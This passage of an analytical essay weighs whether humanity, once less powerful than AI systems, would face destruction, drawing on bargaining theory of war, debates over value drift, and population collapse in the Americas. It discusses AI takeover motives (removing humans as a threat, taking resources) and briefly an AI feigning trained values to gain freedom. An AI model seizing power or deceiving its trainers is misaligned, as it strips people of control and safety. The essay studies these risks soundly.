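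Grilo's other comparison is a better test, because both groups are alive. People born before 1960 control a shrinking share of the world's resources, and he would not say that people born later pose a great risk to them. Barnett fairly replies, citing medical spending and taxes, that the young can hurt the old. But the young have not tried to get rid of the old, and several things that hold them back might be missing between humans and AI systems.

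One is upbringing, in which the young learned many of their values from the people they would replace, over nearly two decades when the old held almost all the power. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying, in a conversation with Katja Grace, that AIs will get their values in much the same way. Adults pressure children to act as if they share adult values, and eventually the children do. Companies will put similar pressure on AIs, because an AI that acts as if it has our values makes a better product.

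A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* objects that upbringing works on children only because of how human brains grow and learn. Another replies that imitation does seem to be working with language models so far, and that it will stay anchored to human values while humans are still a large part of the economy. The second point is not very reassuring for the long run, because a group that loses control may well stop being a large part of the economy. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith says he thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will be trained to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that their values will resemble ours.

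Old people also rely on the young for care and income, and the young rely on the old for childcare, money and experience. The generations are related too, so someone who votes to cut pensions may be cutting her own mother's. The law protects pensioners, but even without it, family ties would give most voters a reason not to cut pensions. An AI system might need nothing from humans and have no family ties to them.

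The young also expect to grow old, so self-interest gives them a reason to treat the old decently. A woman of 30 who votes to abolish pensions is voting to abolish the one she would draw in 35 years. An AI system would not become an ageing human, so it would need some other reason to treat humans decently.

People born before 1960 are also a poor stand-in for humanity because nobody can join their group. Nearly all of them will be dead by the 2070s whatever the young do, and no one will call that the destruction of a group. Humans keep having children, so if humans became a less powerful group, each new generation would be born into the same position, and the danger would last as long as humans remained less powerful.

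Finally, when one human generation replaces another, there are still humans afterwards, however badly the handover goes for the old. A handover to AI systems could instead cause human extinction. Counting the AIs as part of "humanity" would not help the people who were about to be killed.

One possible similarity between AIs and younger generations does favour Hanson. People born after 1960 have never acted as a single bloc against their elders, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that AIs would not act as a bloc against humans either. Smart people could presumably beat everyone else in a fight, the commenter writes, but they don't see themselves as a side, and they have interests that a fight would not serve. Another commenter doubts that this would help humans much if none of the AIs were reliably on the humans' side. Humans could suffer just as badly from AIs fighting one another.

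### The dispute over value drift

Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of future change. On this view, people dread value drift, the change in a society's values from one generation to the next. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace tells Hanson it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks is good. Hanson replies that human values have already changed enormously, including those about family, gender, religion and work, and would keep changing without AI. He thinks argument had little to do with these changes. Some cultures grew and others copied them, and their values spread along with everything else. Farming societies, for example, pushed people towards obedience and hierarchy. Now that rich countries depend less on those values, people have partly returned to the looser ways of foragers at home, while remaining "hyper-farmers"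 at work.

Grace suggests that these changes may be superficial, and that core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. She would not mind if she stopped enjoying broccoli, but she would still want to eat food she enjoyed. Hanson says the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and he doubts that there is a principled place to draw the line between superficial and core values. Someone may not mind if a song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as people still like music. They may not even mind losing music if people enjoy something else that is difficult and lets them show skill.

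Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value, which seems to me enough to meet the objection. Someone can be unsure of the limits of their values and still be sure about some cases. Grace is fairly sure that a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows would lack what she cares about.

In a second conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether people from the past would object to the present. He thinks an average ancient Greek would get over the shock, see a lot of good in our world, and on reflection endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson says such a visitor would still be appalled that we have abandoned the old gods, neglect our family lines, and talk back to our elders. Mowshowitz suspects that much ancient worship was practical, and that someone who learned that Apollo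 no longer brought any benefits would be fine with giving him up.

Carlsmith also thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the ancients would be, but he mainly objects to Hanson's appeal to how glad we are that the Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not create somebody with different values. If we accidentally brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood everything and thought it over. Perhaps they would. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, and then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

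Hanson cannot easily accept this, because he denies that reasoning has much to do with how values change. He seems to believe that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should follow their example in leaving the future alone. Carlsmith says this seems likely to leave us with successors who would horrify us. If uncontrolled drift would make the future worthless, people who care about the future have a reason to exert *more* control over it.

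Hanson reasons that ordinary drift is acceptable and AI drift is no worse, so AI drift is acceptable too. Someone who thinks AI drift would be a disaster can accept the comparison but conclude that ordinary drift was an existential risk all along, overlooked because it was slow. A commenter on Grace's post takes a similar position, comparing value drift to ageing, which is a problem even though it happens to everyone. On this view, making AIs share today's human values would not be enough, because their values and ours could still drift afterwards. The commenter hopes people will learn to judge which changes are good before they allow very large ones. Hanson worries that a civilisation that tried to prevent drift would have to stop its descendants from settling other stars, and would slowly decay.

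Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress instead of fixing today's opinions forever. He also rejects Hanson's talk of brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips, and somebody diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. That person has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Still, Carlsmith admits that trying to control future people's values makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem.

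The dispute over drift matters a great deal for whether the future will be good, but much less for whether anyone will be killed, and Carlsmith separates the two questions. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century agreed about most things and still killed each other in large numbers, while many people today live peacefully beside neighbours whose values they find repellent. To show that AI systems would be no more dangerous than future humans, Hanson has to show that they would be no more likely to murder people or seize power. He relies partly on legal and social incentives, but Carlsmith doubts that these would still protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power.

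### What happens when change speeds up

The people of 1524 were safe from the people of 2024 because change was slow enough for them to die first. Suppose it takes 500 years for a society to change so much that people like its present members no longer have any say in it. A woman who is 20 at the start and lives to 70 sees a tenth of this change and dies 450 years before it is complete. If the change happens ten times faster, it takes 50 years and is complete when she is 70. If it happens a hundred times faster, it takes five years and is complete when she is 25. In both of these faster cases, she has to live among the people or machines that displaced her.

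Large accelerations have happened before. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that 20,000 years ago the economy doubled about every 250,000 years, that a few centuries ago it doubled about every 1,000 years, and that it now doubles about every 15 years. He thinks it could double every year and "we'd still be adapting". At that rate, growth that would take 500 years at today's pace would take about 33 years. Hanson says that change will not outrun our ability to adapt, and Mowshowitz asks who "we" are. Hanson answers that he means whoever the dominant actors in the economy are, so his claim offers no reassurance to a group that is no longer dominant.

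Hanson's scenario involves a much greater difference in speed. Econlib's *The Age of Em* (2016) covers an exchange about his book on emulated human brains, or "ems", which would experience thousands of years in one human year. Hanson suggests that ordinary humans might become the retirees of this world, and that ems might be reluctant to rob or kill them if the two groups shared institutions and social ties. The economist Bryan Caplan replied that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be about 40% per human year. That implies roughly 100 em generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is about 0.39. Over 20 ordinary human generations, or about five centuries, the same 0.5% would add up to less than 10%.

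Caplan's calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the risk from each generation of ems as independent. Ems that had respected human property for 50 generations might be less likely to seize it in the next. Hanson replied that a "reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", so he was not claiming that humans would be safe. He added that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last only a year or two of human time.

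Faster change also leaves less time for upbringing. Parents have years to notice that a child is becoming cruel and do something about it, but people might have only weeks to notice this in an AI system about to gain power over them. Slow change is not necessarily safe either. It protects the people alive today, who may die before AI systems become dominant, but their great-grandchildren would still face that dominance.

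### What the comparison refutes

The low natural risk in 1524 supports Grilo's point that a lack of control does not by itself imply a high existential risk. His example also counts against inferring danger just because AI systems will have different values and more power than we do, since later generations of humans have usually had both compared with earlier ones.

But it does not show that humans would be safe among more powerful AI systems. If those systems were more like strangers than like children, we could not judge the risk from either of Grilo's comparisons. Barnett's hunter-gatherers would be a closer match, since the industrial societies that displaced them were also strangers.

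## Why a powerless group might be destroyed

Powerlessness makes a group's destruction possible, but does not by itself make it likely. A large country could destroy a small neighbour in almost any year, yet it hardly ever tries. People who infer danger from powerlessness usually have one of four causes in mind. The stronger party may want to remove a threat, may take things the weaker group needs to live, or may do the group fatal harm while pursuing something else. Power may also pass from people who would have prevented such harm to people who would not.

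Bales discusses versions of all four for AI systems that have already gained great power. He assumes for the sake of argument that these systems do not care about human flourishing, so his reasoning is about what they would do and gives little evidence about how likely they are to exist.

### Removing a threat

Humans could switch an AI system off or build a competitor to it. Bales thinks this could give the system a reason to seek power over humans even if it wanted nothing else from them.

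But a system with power over a group need not destroy it. Bales points out that a system might only need to keep humans away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do with private citizens. How much further it would go depends on its goals. It would face little threat from anyone if its only task were to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute. But if its goal were to make as much money as possible, indefinitely, it would lose a little from every interruption, so it might treat even minor human interference as a threat and repress it.

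Grace objects that taking over the world takes far more effort than most goals justify. She would like some good romance, for example, and ruling the universe would probably help, but the effort required is so absurd that she never considers it. AI systems might find a takeover easier, partly because they could better survive the end of human civilisation. She replies that a takeover would have to be so much easier for them that a laughable plan became their best option, and that nobody has shown this.

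This motive also weakens as the group does, because a group that cannot hurt anyone is not worth removing. The groups most at risk here can no longer win a fight but can still cause trouble. The stronger party could guard against them, but it would have to pay for guards every year. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it once. By that reasoning, a weak but persistent enemy is in some danger, because defeating it costs less than continuing to guard against it.

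### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

A party that is growing stronger could promise to leave the weaker one enough to live on. War destroys things, so some division of what is in dispute is normally better for both sides than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division partly because of the commitment problem, in which nobody can enforce the agreement and one side will later have a reason to break it.

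Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather that both lived in peace than risk a gunfight. Even so, neither can trust the other not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace by punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the one who shot him.

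A similar problem arises when power shifts from one group to another. Suppose two groups share land that yields 100 units of food a year. A war would ruin a fifth of the land for good, and the winner would take the rest. The declining group has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on.

- If they fight now, the declining group can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 units a year, and the rising group 0.3 × 80 = 24.
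- The rising group could offer the other 60 units a year for good and keep 40. Both would do better than by fighting.
- Next year, however, the rising group could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 units from a war. It would no longer settle for 40, and the declining group could hope for at most 36.

The declining group can see this coming, so it turns down the offer of 60 and fights for an expected 56. The rising group could hand over all 100 units this year, but the extra 44 would only make up for about two years of the later shortfall. For groups that care almost as much about later years as about this one, Powell's model predicts war whenever

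Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in the declining group's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. In the example, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than 0.2. If the group's chance of winning fell by only 10 percentage points, the left side would be 0.08 and the two groups could keep the peace.

Powell stresses that the shift has to be rapid as well as large. A slow decline gives the weaker group many good years first, so it may not fight if it discounts distant losses. But a group that cared equally about every future year might still fight at the start, because it would count the whole decline.

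In this model the *declining* group starts the war. Fearon emphasises that it attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects an attack later. In his version, the rising side can push the other down to what it would expect from a war, which in the example is 0.2 × 80 = 16 units. A group that can live on 16 units would survive that peace, whereas fighting now carries a 30% chance of losing everything. The calculation counts only food, so a group that cared mainly about survival might sensibly accept the bad peace.

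The commitment problem therefore explains why violence may break out while a group is losing power. It explains much less about the danger to a group that has already lost it. That danger depends on whether the group's remaining share is enough to live on. As the group's chance of winning a fight falls towards zero, so does the share it can win by threatening one.

The rising side has a reason to keep the peace while its power grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that this is hard to reconcile with Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which they class as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. A rising side may attack because of the gunslingers' problem, in which it expects an attack and decides not to wait because whoever strikes first has a much better chance of winning. Fearon shows that no peaceful bargain holds if the advantage of striking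 first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that it has often been so large. Even in July 1914, he says, leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever they agreed.

Preventive motives seem more common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself. He also describes a remedy, in which the rising state gives up some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their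 rivals gain some too.

A group can also lose a great deal without any war. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over land that provides military strength. If each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight. One state keeps demanding more land, each time just enough to leave the other indifferent between conceding and fighting. They fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance a lot.

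In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which grew partly out of an online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai, Goldstein (2025) applies this kind of model to AI systems with broadly human abilities. He thinks commitment problems would be especially likely because any peace terms would probably change as power shifted. Both sides might also misjudge each other, since it is hard to measure what an AI system can do. A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare civilians or cities because both sides have them, but Goldstein notes that AI systems may have neither. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's laws, humans and AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would badly harm both.

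It may not be so hard for AI systems to make believable promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that advanced AI systems could let their rivals inspect copies of them, which no human government can do. That might work well between two AI systems, but humans would have to understand what they were inspecting, and if they could do that reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem.

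### Taking what the group lives on

A stronger party can also destroy a group by taking its land, water or energy, even if it neither fears nor needs the group. When easily available stocks are limited, or stealing is easier than producing, the stronger party may gain by taking what the weaker group needs to survive. In other cases both can gain. A new mining technique, as Bales says, can leave everyone with more metal.

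A stronger party could destroy the group without being hostile to it. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could both be happy with a universe of red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals. Bales quotes a more alarming version from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the AI does not hate you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

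Yudkowsky's version needs an AI system that never has enough. Most agents we know of are not like that, and Grace gives two reasons why AI systems might not be either. First, their goals may be short-term. Somebody who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems to do so. Second, a system can pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, and plan and forecast much as a good manager does, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because they do not behave that way.

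These reasons for doubt do not prove safety. Bales adds that even modest AI systems could, in large enough numbers, strip humans of what they need, just as locusts can clear a field although each eats little. He considers the case for insatiable AI systems speculative, but thinks that if they did exist, the argument that they would radically disempower humanity would be fairly strong.

Weakness may protect a group from being attacked as a threat, but it doesn't protect a group whose land others want. The land is worth just as much, and it is easier to take from a group that cannot resist.

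### Harm that nobody intended

A group may also die because the stronger party changes the world they share. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that people who plant trees, poison forests or kill the life in rivers decide what later generations must live with. They have a kind of power over people they may never think about. AI systems could likewise make the Earth less hospitable to humans, for instance by heating or polluting it while running their own industries.

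A stronger party can destroy a group through neglect, without hating or fearing it. But most side effects fall well short of destroying a whole group. Grace describes a world in which AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. People buy huge amounts of stuff and wonder whether it is too much, but the systems never have a reason to kill anyone. To destroy a people that lives in many places, a side effect has to reach nearly all of them and be too fast or too severe for them to adapt. The stronger party must also be unwilling to prevent it, even if prevention would be easy.

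That last condition depends on who the stronger party is. Humans who poison a river often stop when they learn that other humans drink from it, because of conscience, protest or the law. A party that felt none of these pressures might carry on, even if it would lose very little by stopping.

### When those who care no longer decide

People who want humanity to survive now have a say in many decisions. If AI systems came to shape civilisation, humanity could lose this safeguard, which Bales describes. The loss wouldn't kill anyone by itself, but it would make the other dangers worse.

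Humans could lose the safeguard without a fight. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), of which Grace is the main author, sets out how this might happen:

1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to them wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, because they will be good enough to manipulate the situation.
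4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

The argument could also start from AI systems being faster or cheaper rather than wiser. AI Impacts gives the example of driving, where human control may soon be a disadvantage and become rare. It also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the related difficulty of choosing whom to trust. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. Many adults would apply to run it for him, and he would struggle to tell those who cared about his interests from those who were good at interviews.

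AI Impacts' main objection concerns the first four steps. People already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it doesn't generally disempower them, even though it makes many "decisions". For example, a navigation program chooses the route to a destination the driver has picked. This is a strong objection to the claim that superior competence alone takes control away from people, but it is weaker when AI systems also choose the goals, or when people can no longer tell what the systems' choices will lead to.

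The fifth step essentially infers catastrophe from powerlessness, and nothing in the first four supports it. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, an overview of such arguments, concludes that losing control is not necessarily bad but is "prima facie a very bad sign". That seems a fair description of Bales's safeguard. Losing control is a bad sign because people who want to survive usually try to, and one would need some reason to expect the new decision-makers to try on their behalf.

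Grace suggests that because humans differ in their values, a future under AI systems whose values fell within the human range need not be worse, by any one person's standards, than a future under other humans. She finds it plausible that training could bring AI values that close, since image generators have learned what faces look like far better than a person could describe them and hardly ever leave out the nose. But she also mentions the danger that a system might pretend to have learned the values its trainers wanted in order to gain its freedom, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

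### Gorillas, gnats and corporations

Many people find a comparison with other animals more persuasive than any list of premises. Humans dominate the Earth, and the fate of gorillas depends far more on humans than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo sets out what he calls the "second species" argument for danger from AI. He reasons that intelligence gave humans more control over the world than any other species has, by letting them build complex societies and advanced technology. If AI systems become better than humans at building these and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful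 "species" on Earth and lose the chance to create a worthwhile future.

Carlsmith likes the comparison, although he calls it "very far from airtight logic". It has at least two gaps, because a more intelligent species might not be in control, and things might not go badly even if another species were in control.

Grace's objections mostly concern the first gap. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and among humans, intelligence seems to bring only a moderate advantage. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that MENSA, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. Grace doubts that humans are too alike for such comparisons to tell us much, because the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is often large. In chess, for example, computers reached amateur level in the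 1950s but did not reach the world champion's level until 1997.

She also questions whether individual intelligence explains human dominance. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person in present-day America can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from knowledge that many people have gathered and shared, and from living in a society that lets people use it. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bomb. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any human might therefore gain little power on its own, especially if people refused to let it own property or hold office.

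This is a good objection to the idea of a lone machine genius taking over the world. It is less reassuring about a large population of AI systems, because Grace guesses that they would probably be better than humans at absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating with one another, the abilities she thinks made humans powerful.

The gnat example is also weak reassurance, because elephants and gnats want few of the same things, so it hardly matters which is cleverer. Humans and gorillas both want land, and AI Impacts' version of the argument relies on human wishes tending to prevail in such conflicts. But the ability to win a conflict doesn't determine how often conflicts will arise or how far the winner will go. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out. To show that a stronger group would destroy a weaker one, the argument needs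 one of the causes already described, such as a need for the land.

Grace's comparison with corporations raises a different problem for the argument. A company may pursue only revenue, nobody knows how to give it exactly the right goals, and it can do much more than any individual, yet few people think companies will end humanity.

The obvious reply is that corporations consist of humans and depend on them. A company that starved the population would lose its staff and customers, and employees with families would refuse to take part long before that. Another possible reply is that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to do that much damage. Grace asks only that the argument for AI catastrophe state such differences between corporations and AI.

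A powerful organisation with selfish goals may still pose no existential danger if it cannot run without the people it might harm. A company staffed entirely by AI systems, selling to other companies like it, would not have this restraint. It would therefore be a mistake to take comfort from today's corporations without asking whether they will continue to depend on people.

Bowkis (2025) argues in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that people have also kept some control over states and corporations by setting similarly powerful bodies against them. For example, the European Union can regulate a social media company, and states can impose sanctions on an aggressive state. Bowkis uses this to answer the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who worried about the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. But the EU also consists of humans. To restrain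 powerful AI systems in the same way, people would need other powerful AI systems that were reliably on their side.

### The middle range of capability

A party's motive for dominating a group depends on how much stronger it is than that group. An AI system that is too weak cannot gain power over humans, while one that is far stronger than humans has little reason to want it, because it can do every job better itself and has nothing to fear from them. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" between these extremes, in which the system is strong enough to overpower humans but can still gain from their labour or suffer from their resistance.

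Bales thinks it is an open question whether this middle range exists. If AI systems improve fairly steadily, they will probably pass through it. But perhaps any system that could overpower humanity would already be too capable to need human workers or fear human anger. Abilities may be uneven, though, so a system that was superb at hacking and strategy but poor at repairing power lines might seize power and still need electricians. The outcome is harder to predict with many AI systems at different levels, since the strongest might decide what happened to humans, or those in the middle might use other AI systems as workers instead of humans.

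A group in the middle range does not necessarily face destruction. A stronger party that wants the group's labour has a reason to keep it alive, perhaps in miserable conditions, though one that only fears the group does not. In either case, the stronger party might do better by trading than by using force. Bales's argument for domination is most straightforward if force works better than trade, which he thinks is far from inevitable.

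AI systems above the middle range of capability would have less reason to dominate humans. Bales suggests that they might then leave humans alone, particularly if their goals were narrow. But he also warns that such capable systems could change the world dramatically, and that they would lose an incentive to avoid harming people who had nothing to offer them.

Bargaining matters much less when one group is far weaker than the other, because the weaker group has little to offer or withhold. A builder who neither fears ants nor wants their labour will still destroy their nest if it is where the foundations have to go. Similarly, a far weaker group could survive for a long time because its neighbour had no use for its land, then lose everything when the neighbour found one.

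## What has happened to less powerful peoples and species

The hunter-gatherers Barnett discusses fared badly when industrial societies grew up around them, and so did many farming peoples. But some of these peoples recovered within a lifetime, and other groups have lacked power over their world for centuries without coming close to destruction. Judging how dangerous powerlessness is requires knowing roughly how often each outcome occurred and what the groups that disappeared had in common.

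### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the inhabitants of the Americas before European diseases reached them. Historians estimate the population from tribute records, the reported sizes of armies, early colonial censuses and the number of houses in ruined towns. Published estimates for Mexico alone range from under 3 million to over 52 million.

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, collected 119 regional estimates of the population of the Americas before Europeans arrived. They added up every possible combination of the regional figures. The median total was 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

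By 1600 about 6 million people remained, a fall of 90%. Koch and colleagues give a range of 87% to 92%, but this is too narrow because it accounts only for uncertainty in the starting population. They found too few regional estimates for the years after 1600 to estimate the uncertainty in the later figure. Earlier estimates of the loss range from 40% to 95%.

Genetic evidence favours a high estimate of the decline in Native American populations. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that the effective population size of Native American groups fell by about 90% on average over the last 20 generations. Effective population size measures how many people contributed to later generations, not how many were alive. The declines ranged from 59% on the Pacific coast of South America to more than 99% among some Mexican peoples.

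Disease did most of the killing. Koch and colleagues list at least eight major diseases, including smallpox, measles and influenza, that were new to the Americas. Suppose that each one killed 30% of the people still alive when it arrived, which was not unusual for a disease new to a population. The share left after all eight would be

0.7^8 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of Europeans, but it was a single disease.

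Epidemics often travelled ahead of the explorers and killed people who had never met a European. At least at first, these deaths were an unplanned side effect. But conquest made the diseases deadlier. The Spanish and Portuguese enslaved people and forced them to move. Crops failed because too few healthy workers were left to tend them, the sick had nobody to nurse them, and birth rates fell. Koch and colleagues report no evidence that genetic differences made the epidemics more severe. They treat disease as the main cause of the collapse and do not estimate separate shares for war, slavery and famine. Those shares would be hard to estimate because the causes often combined, as when a man weakened by forced labour died of measles.

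### Counting peoples instead of people

A people can lose nine-tenths of its members and still exist, so figures for the whole population do not show how many peoples disappeared. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) states that colonisation ended about 75% of the known indigenous societies of Brazil. This is probably the closest available figure to a rate of destruction for weaker peoples, but it is rough. It appears in passing, once for Brazil and once for the Brazilian Amazon. It leaves out societies that vanished before anyone recorded their names, and it does not distinguish peoples who died out from peoples whose survivors joined their neighbours.

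Hamilton and colleagues studied the 238 contacted societies in Brazil that survived. For many of these, detailed censuses cover the last 40 to 50 years, and some older estimates go back more than a century. They date contact from the start of lasting peaceful relations with outsiders.

Twenty-two of the populations had an estimate from before contact, when they were on average 5.5 times larger than when contact began. Much of the loss therefore came before any official or missionary had made peace with them. A partly different set of 24 populations shrank by an average of 43% after contact, reaching their lowest point about nine years later. If both averages applied to the same population, about a tenth of it would be left.

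Individual peoples could collapse quickly. According to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, the Nambikwara lost 90% of their population in the eight years to 1956, and the Munduruku lost 93% over 81 years. Disease was the main cause in both cases.

About 85% of the surviving populations grew after contact, most of them by 3% to 4% a year, which is among the fastest growth recorded anywhere. At 4% a year, a people that had fallen from 1,000 to 200 would return to 1,000 in about 41 years. Much of the growth came from births, and some came from immigration and groups merging.

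Later epidemics were also milder. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Death rates fell over the decades and, independently, with the time since a society's first peaceful contact.

So a people could survive even the loss of 80% or 90% of its population. Those that survived the first decade usually grew again, as long as they had land. Hamilton and colleagues similarly say that today's isolated peoples could survive in the long run, but only with access to protected habitats large enough to feed them and their descendants.

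### Peoples who still avoid contact

Some groups face these dangers today. According to Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries avoid contact with outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. About 95% of these groups live in the Amazon, and 124 are in Brazil.

The total depends on how groups are counted. In Brazil, Survival International counts each separate group, even if two groups probably belong to the same people. Elsewhere it usually counts related groups as one. It accepts indirect evidence, such as hunting trails and abandoned houses, when the government has verified it. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) reported at least 50 isolated groups in lowland South America. Survival International's total is almost four times as high, but this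 does not mean that the number of groups has grown that much since then.

Survival International judges that 96% of the groups are at risk from people extracting resources from their land. Loggers threaten nearly 65% of the groups, miners more than 40%, and agribusiness more than 20%, and many groups face several threats at once. Drug traffickers threaten more than 30%, and missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. These figures don't measure how many people have died.

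The causes of death are hard to separate here too. In Arariboia, in the north-eastern Brazilian Amazon, loggers and ranchers have been destroying the forest where uncontacted Awá people live. A Guajajara man who patrols the area says the Awá have almost no food left and would die of disease if outsiders contacted them. Armed loggers and others have killed six of the Guajajara patrolmen. An Awá family there could die of hunger, measles or gunshot wounds, and the underlying cause in each case would be outsiders' desire for the trees.

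Survival International, a campaigning organisation, also claims that almost half of the 196 groups could disappear within ten years if current activities continue. This is a warning, not a measured rate. Daniel Aristizabal, the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told the news site Mongabay that he did not have enough information to endorse the claim, though he agreed that the world was at a tipping point (*Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025).

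A people can also end through assimilation. Hamilton and colleagues note that some Brazilian societies are now almost completely part of the market economy, and they worry that knowledge held only by older people will be lost. A population can grow by 4% a year while its language dies out. Freely chosen assimilation is not destruction, but it is often hard to tell how free the choice was. A family might move to town because it prefers the schools, or because ranchers fenced off the river it depended on.

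### Groups shut out of power inside states

Most groups without power live inside a state that other people run. The Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) data record how much access each politically relevant ethnic group has to its country's central government each year. A group is politically relevant if a party or movement claims to represent it in national politics, or if the state systematically excludes its members.

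Some groups rule alone or almost alone, and others are senior or junior partners in a shared government. The rest have no share in central power, and EPR classifies them by why they lack it. A "powerless" group has no influence at the centre, but the state does not deliberately discriminate against it. A "discriminated" group is one whose members the state actively keeps out. A third category covers groups that have excluded themselves, for example by declaring their region independent.

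These categories measure a group's access to government, which is not quite the same as its ability to win a conflict. A group that faces discrimination might still be large, rich and well armed, and a junior partner in a coalition might be helpless against the army.

Researchers can combine EPR with a second dataset to find out which groups suffer deliberate killing. Fjelde, Hultman and colleagues (2021) describe this dataset in *Introducing the Ethnic One-Sided Violence dataset*. It builds on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of governments and armed groups that deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a single year. In the codebook, *The Ethnic One-Sided Violence Dataset*, Schubiger and Fjelde (2019) count 795 such cases between 1989 and 2013, each covering one perpetrator in one year. Almost half were in Africa and about 31% in Asia. Fjelde, Hultman and colleagues then identified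 the victims' ethnic groups wherever their sources allowed.

The data record only whether a perpetrator killed members of a group in a given year, and in principle one identified victim is enough for the group to be counted. They therefore cannot show how likely a powerless group is to be destroyed. Schubiger and Fjelde decided against publishing death counts for each group because the evidence was too uneven. The data also exclude deaths from disease and starvation, and so would have excluded most of the deaths in the Americas after 1492.

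They can still help explain why governments attack particular groups. In a paper summarised by the Swiss research network SNIS, members of the same team argue that ethnic exclusion is the main driver of ethnic killing by states in civil wars. *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War* (Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues, 2019) describes more specifically how a government facing an opposition movement attacks the ethnic group from which the movement draws support, including people who have never opposed the government. In Guatemala, for instance, the rebels had little support at first, but the government attacked the Maya indiscriminately.

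Cederman and colleagues find that such killing makes civil war with the group more likely in later years, especially if the group has not rebelled before. A government that kills civilians to remove a threat may therefore create a larger one. The finding also suggests that exclusion is most dangerous when rulers see the excluded group as a potential enemy.

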